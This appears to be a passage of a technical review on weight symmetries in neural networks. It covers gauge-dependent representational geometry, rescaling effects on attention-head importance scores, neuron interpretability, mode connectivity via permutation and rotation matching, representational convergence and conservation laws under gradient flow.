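Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units on XOR, the task of deciding whether two inputs, each −1 or 1, have different signs. Starting from random weights, 296 networks reached a near-zero loss. These fell into six types in two families. In one family (140 networks), the output depends only on the difference x₂ − x₁, and in the other (156 networks), only on the sum x₁ + x₂. Both families are correct on all four training points, but they compute different functions. At the untrained input (0, 0), the first family outputs "same" and the second outputs "different".

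We can follow the geometry using the weights that the paper lists for each type. One network in the first family computes

2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + √2) + 1/√2, where u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2.

Its counterpart in the second family has a unit that computes ReLU(v + √2), where v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The correlation between the two networks' Gram matrices is −0.03. Adding a copy of that unit to the first network, with its activations tripled and its outgoing weight set to zero, raises the correlation to 0.99. The first network still computes the same function, but its Gram matrix now closely matches that of a network computing a different one and barely resembles its own earlier matrix. Theiss and colleagues call this a double dissociation because networks with the same function can have nearly unrelated geometries, and networks with different functions can have nearly identical ones.

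### Choosing the smallest weights

The ambiguity can disappear if we consider only the networks within an orbit that have the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. For a single ReLU unit with weights 3 and 4, the sum is 25. Rescaling both weights to √12 lowers it to 24, the smallest sum for two weights whose product is 12. An auxiliary unit adds to the sum without helping to compute the function, so networks at the minimum don't have one. In the absolute-value example, this removes the third unit and returns the cosine to 0.

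At the minimum, the coefficients at boundary q add up to the length of β_q, so each feature is weighted in proportion to its contribution to the function. A ReLU unit can face either way across its boundary, so how this total is split between the two directions can remain ambiguous. Theiss and colleagues proved that the split, and with it the Gram matrix, is unique if the essential units alone can reproduce the function at the given width and the matrices β_q w_qᵀ are linearly independent, where w_q is the direction of the incoming weights and bias. All six XOR types meet both conditions.

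The penalty can have no minimum if we replace the incoming weights in its sum with the activations on a set of test inputs. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x − 2) outputs zero on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, so we can keep scaling up its incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weight by the same factor. The activation term stays at zero while the outgoing term shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

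These theorems cover networks with one hidden layer and the symmetries in the paper's catalogue. They identify the geometry of a smallest-weight network, but whether training finds one depends on the optimiser and any penalty on large weights.

### Importance scores that depend on the gauge

Engineers who want to shrink a model often rank its parts by the size of their gradients, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Gradients also depend on the gauge. If the loss depends on two weights only through their product, its derivative with respect to the first weight is the second weight times g, the derivative of the loss with respect to the product. The pairs (3, 4) and (6, 2) have the same product, and therefore the same g, but the first weight's gradient is 4g in the first pair and 2g in the second.

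*Same Function, Different Gradients* applies this to attention heads. Multiplying a head's query matrix by c and dividing its key matrix by c divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c, while the function stays the same. For some positive a and b, the square of the head's combined score becomes

S(c)² = a/c² + bc²,

which has no upper limit. Each head has its own c, so we can enlarge the scores one after another until the heads come out in any order we like. The paper proves this for any set of heads whose query and key gradients are all nonzero.

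In 66 tests on attention layers of text classifiers, the original and rescaled versions of the same model typically had only one of their three most important heads in common. The largest practical effect was in a sentiment classifier based on the ELECTRA model. Removing 22 heads according to each version's ranking meant that the two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model had an accuracy of 50.92%, close to guessing, and the other had 94.84%. The public checkpoints in the study were less unbalanced than most of the rescaled versions, but even mild rescaling produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points between the two pruned models in a test on recognising paraphrases.

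Three alternatives selected the same top heads in all 66 tests. The first switches off a head and measures the effect on the output. The second multiplies the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient, so that c cancels. The third balances the paired matrices before computing the gradients. These methods make the ranking reproducible but not necessarily good. A balanced ranking can still select heads for removal that the model depends on.

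### Transformers without arbitrary coordinates

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose building the invariance into the model. They arrange the vectors of the n tokens in a text as the rows of a matrix X and work with the Gram matrix G = XXᵀ, which no rotation of the hidden space can change. A learned function f computes the attention score of tokens i and j from their inner product and their squared lengths:

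s_ij = f(G_ij, G_ii, G_jj).

If A is the resulting matrix of attention weights, the layer replaces X with AX and G with AGAᵀ, so the update could run on G alone. The layer has no value or output matrices because general ones would break the rotation symmetry.

For standard attention heads, François and Ravera suggest training the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V directly, since the separate factors are partly arbitrary. In a model with 768 dimensions and a head size of 64, this would mean training 589,824 entries for each product instead of 98,304 for its two factors combined. The training method would also have to keep each product's rank at 64 or below, or the model could represent functions that the original could not.

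François and Ravera propose a mathematical framework and report no experiments on speed or accuracy. They acknowledge that layer normalisation, biases and elementwise nonlinear functions depend on particular axes, so they claim exact symmetry only for an idealised attention block. Elementwise functions also raise the main objection to Cain's argument, because rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer before applying one generally changes what the network computes.

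### Axes that the network singles out

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or training singles out, so that individual coordinates can carry meaning. Elementwise functions such as ReLU create one because their result depends on the axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1).

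What we can read therefore depends on which activations we examine. In a layer of GELU units, reordering is the only general symmetry, so cosines and single activations both have definite values. ReLU units also allow positive rescaling. The tenfold stretch at the start of this section is one such rescaling, so cosines in a ReLU layer are ambiguous even though each unit keeps its identity. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, we can reorder coordinates and flip their signs, and if we first fold the gains into the matrices that follow, we can apply any rotation. These changes all preserve cosines, but a general rotation leaves single coordinates without a fixed meaning. We can apply any invertible change of basis to queries and keys without rotary position encoding, so the cosine between two keys has no fixed value.

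The optimiser can also single out axes. Plain gradient descent takes the same step however the axes are rotated, but Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. In a simplified version that divides by the current size, the gradient (3, 4) becomes (1, 1), which points in a different direction. If we first rotate the axes so that the gradient is (5, 0), it becomes (1, 0), which keeps the gradient's direction. *Same Function, Different Gradients* found a related effect of scale in AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose updates to a product of two matrices depended on how the scale was divided between them, even after the optimiser's stored history had been converted to match.

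### Evidence from individual neurons

A privileged basis allows single neurons (the hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward blocks) to have clear meanings, but doesn't guarantee it. For several years, the evidence suggested that they lacked clear meanings. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features.

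Studies from 2026 are more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire examined the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The new percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job, and Cammarata presents them as a rough guide.

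*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that the layers share a coordinate system. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

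Counting readable neurons doesn't by itself show that their axes are special, because other axes might be just as readable. Sparsity is a more direct test because rotation destroys it. For example, rotating (5, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (3.5, 3.5). In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. After a random rotation, the activations would be roughly normally distributed, and the strongest 7.8% would account for only about 38% of the activation vector's squared length.

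Some gauge freedom remains even here, because we can still rescale the SwiGLU neurons in Qwen models. A negative factor swaps a neuron's positive and negative activations, and a large one makes the neuron look stronger than its neighbours. Multiplying the absolute value of each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector gives a measure of strength that doesn't depend on the scaling.

Researchers disagree about how much of a model these findings explain. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Even accurate labels for every neuron may not explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

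Larger models need more neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold, although their share of all neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

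## Do separately trained networks differ only by a symmetry?

Two networks with the same architecture and training data end up with very different weights if they start from different random values. Some of the difference is arbitrary, because similar hidden units may be in a different order. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this ordering accounts for the loss barrier between such networks. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) states the conjecture for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of data. Under the conjecture, if SGD finds two solutions θ_A and θ_B, with high probability some permutation π of the hidden units makes the barrier between θ_A and π(θ_B) small.

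The barrier measures how much the loss L rises on the straight line between two weight settings. It is the largest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)].

Two networks with similar losses are linearly mode connected if the loss barrier between them is near zero. The absolute-value network has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 1). Halfway between this network and a copy with its two units swapped, the incoming weights are (0, 0), so the output is always zero. With squared error on the inputs 2 and −2, the loss is 0 at both ends and 4 in the middle. Swapping the copy's units back makes the networks identical and removes the barrier.

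Real pairs of networks are not exact copies. A small barrier is a weaker condition than equality up to a symmetry, because two networks can compute different functions and still meet it, as long as their mixtures also have a low loss.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the conjecture from a strong one. In the weak version, the permutation can depend on the pair of networks. In the strong version, each network gets a single permutation, after which the loss is low along the line between any two of them. Aligning networks B and C with A doesn't guarantee that B and C are then aligned with each other, so success in aligning pairs supports only the weak version.

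### How to match two networks

Trying every permutation is impossible, since a layer of 512 units has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ orderings. Activation matching instead runs both networks on the same inputs and correlates every unit in a layer of A with every unit in the same layer of B. It then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, a linear assignment problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. Taking the most correlated pair first can give a lower total. Suppose the first unit of A has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with the two units of B, and the second has correlations of 0.8 and 0.1. Taking the 0.9 first leaves only the 0.1, for a total of 1.0, but the other pairing gives 1.6.

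Weight matching pairs units that have similar incoming and outgoing weights, so it needs no data. Reordering one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next, so the pairings in different layers depend on each other. No fast method is known for finding the best combination. In practice, researchers solve the assignment problem for one layer while holding the others fixed, then move to the next layer and repeat.

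Both methods end by reordering B's units, mixing the two networks' weights in different proportions, and measuring the loss of each mixture.

### Results with permutations

In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reached a near-zero barrier between independently trained image classifiers. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues point out in *BUMP* (2026) that this worked only for networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than the standard design. Keller Jordan and colleagues extended the *Git Re-Basin* result to networks with batch normalisation or no normalisation, but width still matters. When Kiss and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 photographs, the barriers stayed large after matching at both the standard width and twice that width.

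Moving the wider networks' weights slightly towards those of an aligned partner also improved test accuracy. At 16 times the standard width, moving 10% of the way raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards the same partner without alignment lowered it by 0.07 points, and moving in a random direction made almost no difference.

The conjecture can't hold for every pair of good solutions. *Git Re-Basin* includes a constructed example of solutions that no permutation connects, so whether matching succeeds must depend on which solutions training finds.

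*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why separate runs order their units differently. Random initialisation favours no ordering, and training treats all orderings alike. If we fix some of the weights at the same random values in every run, each feature can end up in the same unit each time, and we can average the networks without first matching their units.

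Fixing weights doesn't always break the symmetry between units, because inputs often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. For example, a unit that gets no input from one pixel may recover that pixel's value from correlated pixels nearby. Two units with different fixed weights may then be able to compute the same features on real data and remain interchangeable in practice. Bürgin and colleagues showed that large fixed weights can prevent this by making it harder for units to swap roles, but they also limit the features the network can learn.

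### When a symmetry connects two solutions

Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, worked out which solutions are connected in simple linear networks. If a network has two single weights whose product must be 12, the solutions (3, 4) and (−3, −4) lie on separate curves, because moving between them would require a weight to pass through zero, where the product would be zero too. For a linear network with l layers of square matrices, and with inputs and targets of full rank, the perfect solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, distinguished by the signs of the matrices' determinants. Swapping two hidden units flips a determinant's sign, so with at least two units per layer, permutations can bring any two solutions into the same piece.

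Two solutions in the same piece are connected by a path of solutions, but that path may be curved. The solutions (12, 1) and (1, 12) lie on one orbit of the rescaling group, and every point on the curve between them has a product of 12. But the midpoint of the straight line between them is (6.5, 6.5), whose product is 42.25. For (120, 0.1) and (0.1, 120), the product at the midpoint is about 3,606. The barrier on the straight line between two networks that differ only by a symmetry can therefore be arbitrarily high. Zhao and colleagues proved this for a broad class of networks in which the last activation function allows rescaling, and showed that permuting the units between the last two layers doesn't always help.

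They also gave a condition for the straight line between two solutions to stay close to the low-loss set. If the low-loss curve between the solutions has curvature at most κ, and the solutions are a short distance d apart, the line strays from the set by at most about κd²/8. Halving the distance by matching would cut this bound to a quarter if the curvature stayed the same.

### Transformers need rotations

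Aligning transformers by permutation alone leaves large loss barriers between them. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore searched a larger set of symmetries. They reordered the attention heads and feed-forward units in each layer, and applied a single rotation or reflection to the residual stream after folding the normalisation gains into the neighbouring matrices. They compared heads using the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which don't depend on the choice of basis inside a head.

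Their best method, learned matching, starts from the weight-matching solution. It repeatedly mixes the two models in roughly equal proportions, computes the loss of the mixture, and adjusts the reorderings and the rotation by gradient descent. Model B computes the same function throughout, so the method can't lower the barrier by retraining B.

Theus and colleagues tested this on six-layer vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, and on two small GPT-2-style language models trained on books.

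| Barrier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For a language model, a barrier of 0.41 means that the worst mixture has about 1.5 times the perplexity expected from the two endpoints. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. Without matching, the factor is about 77. Learned matching improved on weight matching mainly through small corrections to the rotation, and left the reorderings of heads and units almost unchanged.

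*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* applies a similar search to public models, but learns transformations for both models instead of one. A single relative transformation could do the same in principle, but learning two makes the search easier. For two versions of Pythia-160M, one trained on a standard text collection and the other on a deduplicated copy, weight matching lowered the barrier only from 6.28 to 6.04. Learning transformations for both models lowered it to 0.18. The barrier also fell to 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B, but only to 1.53 for OLMo-7B.

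These low barriers overstate how well the models combine. The search used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the barriers were measured on held-out articles from the same collection. For Pythia-6.9B, a mixture with 10% of one model and 90% of the other had a perplexity of about 9.8, compared with 13 for either model alone, so the search had probably adapted the mixtures to this kind of text. The mixtures did worse on other tasks. Pythia-1B answered 83.9% of a set of science questions correctly, but a mixture of the aligned models answered only 64.4% correctly.

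### The optimiser matters

In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix about equally strong in every direction. When training converges, AdamW's weight decay limits the size of individual weights, whereas Muon's limits how much a matrix can stretch any vector. For sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, they proved that the perfect solutions within either limit form a connected set. For a network with only two hidden units, they constructed a dataset on which the AdamW and Muon solutions are disconnected, and any path between them must reach a loss of at least ½.

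They then trained GPT-2-style models on five text datasets. After alignment with Theus and colleagues' method, models trained with the same optimiser had straight-line barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. Adding one trained bend to the path reduced these to between 0.01 and 0.06. A bent path also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model, with losses between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points shown.

The AdamW and Muon models still differed in a way that these symmetries can't remove. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. In one layer, the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, was 60.6 for the AdamW model and 139.9 for the Muon model. Reordering hidden units and rotating the residual stream leave singular values unchanged, so they can't turn one matrix into the other. So a low-loss path can connect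 two models even when these symmetries don't account for all the differences between them.

### Model families and separate pretraining runs

Low barriers don't show whether individual coordinates correspond. Sweeney tested this by matching activations in the residual streams of public language models that use RMSNorm, where a coordinate can change sign as well as position. He paired coordinates by the absolute value of their correlation and then read off the sign. Ordinary correlation matching misses the true partner whenever its sign is flipped. On models he had relabelled himself, this method found only about half the true partners, whereas matching by absolute value found all of them.

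Models descended from the same base model kept nearly all their coordinates in place, with 96.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version and 100% for several models and their instruction-tuned versions. The match can identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 1.000 with its true parent, 0.915 with a close relative of the parent, and 0.002 with a model from the previous Qwen generation.

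This fits *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), which says that linear connectivity commonly appears when models share early training or when someone has aligned them. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one to classify news articles and one to classify reviews, and averaged their weights without any matching. The averaged model classified 91.2% of the news articles correctly. When he relabelled one copy's coordinates before averaging, accuracy was 27.0%.

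Separate pretraining runs gave a very different result. Sweeney fitted several kinds of map between the activations of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and scored their predictions on new text by R². An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the map does worse than always predicting the average.

| Map between the two models | R² on new text |
|---|---|
| Same coordinates | −0.97 |
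| Permutation | −0.74 |
| Signed permutation | −0.72 |
| Rotation or reflection | 0.15 |
| General linear map | 0.47 |

Some individual coordinates did match. In three pairs of models, Sweeney found that between 0.5% and 3.1% of coordinates had the same partner and sign on several kinds of text. He then pushed one of these coordinates in one model and its partner in the other, and compared the changes in the models' outputs. For the ten pairs with opposite signs in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, the correlation was 0.185 with the fitted sign and −0.010 without it. The signs are therefore real, but even these selected coordinates have only loosely similar effects.

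Activation matching can also miss a correspondence that exists. Sweeney fine-tuned relabelled copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 1,500 steps, keeping a record of each relabelling. Matching the final models directly recovered 60.3% of the coordinates on average, while matching checkpoints two steps apart and combining the results recovered 91.1%. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, the step-by-step method recovered slightly less than direct matching (66.9% against 70.3%), because one bad match corrupts everything after it. In one run, two bad matches left only 0.29% of the coordinates correct. Failing to find a permutation between two pretraining runs therefore doesn't prove that none exists, although even a general linear map fits poorly, which makes an exact match unlikely.

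### Do different models converge on one geometry?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader hypothesis, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as models become more capable, their hidden representations converge towards a shared statistical model of the world, even if some models were trained on images and others on text. Because the hypothesis concerns representations instead of weights, it can also cover models with different architectures.

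*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites two supporting lines of work. One found that coordinates differed between networks but the distances between inputs were consistent. The other, model stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another to test whether the combination still works.

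*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is incomplete unless it specifies a group of allowed transformations. If only rotations and reflections are allowed, convergence requires the distances between inputs' representations to be the same in each model. Models with different widths, tokenisers and training objectives generally can't meet this requirement.

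In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling the data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, the upward trend largely disappeared for CKA and Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation), but remained for measures of whether two models give an input the same nearest neighbours.

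Two models can match on which inputs are neighbours but differ on the distances between them. Suppose one model places three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 30. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but no rotation or reflection maps one arrangement onto the other. The corrected results are therefore evidence that models increasingly match on which inputs are similar, but not that they converge on the same geometry up to a rotation.

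Architecture can also produce similarity without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. The trained models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

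Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the findings conflict because researchers use different criteria for alignment, and they arrange these criteria in a single mathematical ordering. They extend the comparison to thousands of independent training runs of two theoretical models, and find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria the runs reliably meet.

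## Do weight symmetries constrain what training finds?

A parameter symmetry links many weight settings that compute the same function, but each training run ends at only one of them. For some symmetries, we can use the starting weights to work out which one. The argument uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

### A constant of training

Consider a ReLU unit with incoming weight w, outgoing weight a and no bias, so that f(x) = a ReLU(wx). Rescaling the weights to sw and a/s leaves the function unchanged, so the loss L doesn't change either. Its derivative with respect to s is therefore zero. At s = 1, the chain rule gives

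w ∂L/∂w − a ∂L/∂a = 0.

So the gradient is perpendicular to (w, −a), the direction in which rescaling moves the weights. For the weights (w, a) = (3, 4), the gradient is (4g, 3g) for some number g, and its inner product with (3, −4) is 12g − 12g = 0.

Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its own derivative, so dw/dt = −∂L/∂w and da/dt = −∂L/∂a. It follows that

d/dt (w² − a²) = −2(w ∂L/∂w − a ∂L/∂a) = 0.

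The difference w² − a² keeps its starting value throughout training, regardless of the data. For a unit with many connections, the constant is the sum of the squared incoming weights and bias minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights.

This constant identifies where the weights are on the orbit, and it can differ between weights that compute the same function. For example, the pairs (3, 4) and (6, 2) compute the same function, but w² − a² is −7 for the first and 32 for the second.

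Suppose all inputs are positive and the target is 2x, so training has to reach aw = 2. One run starts at w = √3 and a = 0, where w² − a² = 3. This difference stays constant during training, so the run ends at w = 2, a = 1, the only positive solution to both equations. A second run starts with tiny equal weights, such as w = a = 0.01. Its difference is 0, so it ends at w = a = √2. Both trained networks compute 2x, but for the input 3, the hidden activation is 6 in the first and about 4.24 in the second.

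Nguyen and Montúfar give the general solution for a linear network with two positive weights. If the constant is c and the target product is α, the first weight ends at

w² = (c + √(c² + 4α²))/2.

The formula also covers the ReLU example because w and the inputs stay positive, so the ReLU acts as the identity. The balanced solution has the smallest sum of squared weights, 4 compared with 5 for the other run. In this example, training from a tiny balanced start therefore selects the hidden geometry of the smallest-weight solution without any penalty on large weights.

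### Constants for other symmetries

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives constants for three common symmetries from a single theorem. The table adds the constants for an attention head without rotary position encoding.

| Weights | Change that leaves the function the same | Constant under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding a softmax output | add one number to the weights from one input to all outputs | their sum |
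| Feeding batch normalisation | multiply a unit's weights by a positive factor | their squared length |
| Around a ReLU unit | multiply incoming weights, divide outgoing ones | difference of squared lengths |
| Queries and keys of a head | change of basis A | W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ |
| Values and output of a head | change of basis B | W_V W_Vᵀ − W_Oᵀ W_O |

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that a single attention head has no constants that hold for every dataset except functions of these. Nguyen and Montúfar proved the same for layers with several heads. Both results again assume full-rank matrices, and the second also assumes distinct heads. In grouped-query attention, the subtraction uses the sum of W_Q W_Qᵀ over all query heads in a group.

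### The comparison with Noether's theorem

In 1918, Emmy Noether proved that continuous symmetries of a physical system give rise to conserved quantities. For example, if the laws of motion are the same everywhere in space, total momentum stays constant. The theorem applies to systems whose equations of motion follow from a Lagrangian, a function of positions and velocities. For ordinary objects, these equations determine the acceleration, so a moving object keeps moving when no force acts on it. Gradient flow instead determines the velocity of the weights, so they stop as soon as the gradient is zero. As Nguyen and Montúfar point out, the gradient flow equation doesn't come from a Lagrangian, so Noether's theorem doesn't directly apply.

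In *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021), Hidenori Tanaka and Daniel Kunin approximated training by a system that has a Lagrangian. Some symmetries of the loss were not symmetries of this Lagrangian, so the quantities that would otherwise be conserved under Noether's theorem change during training. Tanaka and Kunin derived an equation for this change.

Gradient flow can also have fewer constants than symmetries. In a linear network W₂W₁x with 2-by-2 matrices, the hidden layer allows any invertible change of basis, which gives four independent directions of symmetry. The constants are the entries of W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, which is symmetric and so has only three independent entries.

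Rotations of the hidden layer have no corresponding constant of training. Nguyen and Montúfar show that every constant h corresponds to a symmetry that moves the weights in the direction in which h rises fastest. If rotation corresponded to a constant in this way, h would rise throughout a full turn yet end at its starting value, which is impossible.

The gradient is always perpendicular to the direction of rotation, but this doesn't guarantee a quantity that stays constant during training. A car can't move sideways, but a driver can reach a parking space beside it by steering while moving forwards and backwards. Gradients from different data can similarly combine to move the weights in a direction that none of them has on its own. Nguyen and Montúfar proved that, under regularity conditions, the number of these extra directions equals the number of symmetries minus the number of constants.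 For a head with queries of length 64, the query-key change of basis has 4,096 dimensions but only 64 × 65/2 = 2,080 constants.

When there is a gap, the constants don't fully determine where training ends. If the 2-by-2 network learns to multiply every input by the same number, the constants determine the singular values of W₁ but not which input directions W₁ stretches most.

The theorem by Kunin and colleagues has an extra condition, so it misses some of the quantities that gradient flow conserves. Nguyen and Montúfar give the example f(x) = we^(2b)x, where adding a number to b and rescaling w to compensate leaves the function unchanged. Gradient flow conserves b − w², but the theorem doesn't cover this symmetry.

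### Why ordinary training breaks the laws

Real gradient descent takes steps of a finite size η, called the learning rate. After one step on the ReLU unit, w² − a² has changed by

η²[(∂L/∂w)² − (∂L/∂a)²].

The terms proportional to η cancel because the gradient is perpendicular to the rescaling direction. In the run that starts at w = √3 and a = 0, suppose the input is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. A step with η = 0.1 raises a to 0.346 and lowers the constant by 0.12, from 3 to 2.88. A step with η = 0.01 lowers it by 0.0012, a hundred times less. Covering the same distance takes about ten times as many steps at the smaller η, so the total change in the constant is roughly ten times smaller.

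Using random batches doesn't break the conservation laws by itself, since the loss on each batch has the same symmetries as the full loss. Weight decay breaks them by shrinking every weight at a rate λ, so under gradient flow w² − a² decays as e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the imbalance halves in about 35,000 steps. Given enough time, both runs in the example would end with nearly equal weights. Marcotte and colleagues proved that every conservation law with weight decay can be obtained from a law without it by multiplying the weights by a factor that undoes the shrinkage.

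Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous steps to the current one, gives the weights inertia. Kunin and colleagues showed that the formerly conserved quantities then behave like a mass on a spring with friction. At common settings, friction dominates and the weights move much as they would without momentum, but at a different speed. At very high momentum, the formerly conserved quantities oscillate.

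Which quantities are conserved depends on the optimiser, even when the steps are tiny. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each derivative. In numerical checks on two-layer linear networks and attention layers, they found no conservation laws except for two single weights, w and a, where |w| − |a| stays constant. Starting from w = √3 and a = 0, this rule reaches w ≈ 2.52 and a ≈ 0.79, compared with 2 and 1 under gradient flow. The constants in the table are therefore a poor guide to language models trained with Adam.

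### Tests on trained networks

Kunin and colleagues ran an early large test in 2020. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet for 100 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images. They varied the weight decay and tracked three kinds of quantity that would stay constant without weight decay and finite steps: sums of weights in the final layer, squared lengths of channels with batch normalisation, and differences in squared length between neighbouring layers without it. Their equations accounted for both effects, and the predicted curves matched the measured ones almost perfectly.

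Only the sums are predictable from the starting weights alone, because they decay exponentially at a rate set by the weight decay. The other two formulas also need the sizes of the gradients measured during training, so they can explain how the quantities change but can't forecast a run. For VGG-16 with batch normalisation, the theory covers 12,751 combinations of weights, which is a small part of a network with millions of weights.

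Batch-normalised weights show how a symmetry can affect training even after its conservation law breaks. Each gradient step is perpendicular to the weight vector, so it lengthens the vector, while weight decay shortens it. When the two effects balance, the vector turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step whatever the data, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, this is about a quarter of a degree.

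Marcotte and colleagues extended the theory to networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. The addition doesn't involve the weights, so each block keeps the constants it would have without the connection. A convolutional block with ReLU has one constant for each hidden channel. But skip connections prevent the last layer of one block from sharing a constant with the first layer of the next, at least when the filters are as large as the image. The analysis doesn't cover normalisation layers.

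To test the effect of finite steps, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs without momentum or weight decay, using ten random starts for each learning rate between 0.001 and 0.005. After a given number of steps, the drift in the first block's constant was roughly proportional to the square of the learning rate, as their theory predicts. The query and key matrices of a small transformer trained on film reviews behaved similarly. However, the ResNet runs lasted only 50 steps, and the predicted limit on the drift grows with every step.

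A longer run by Nguyen and Montúfar gave a more mixed result. They trained a six-layer language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay. As a control, they replaced the minus sign in each constant with a plus sign, which gives a quantity that gradient flow doesn't preserve. The query-key constants drifted much less than their controls. In two layers, the value-output constants also drifted less than their controls at first, but this difference disappeared after about 5,000 steps.

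### Symmetry breaking and stages of learning

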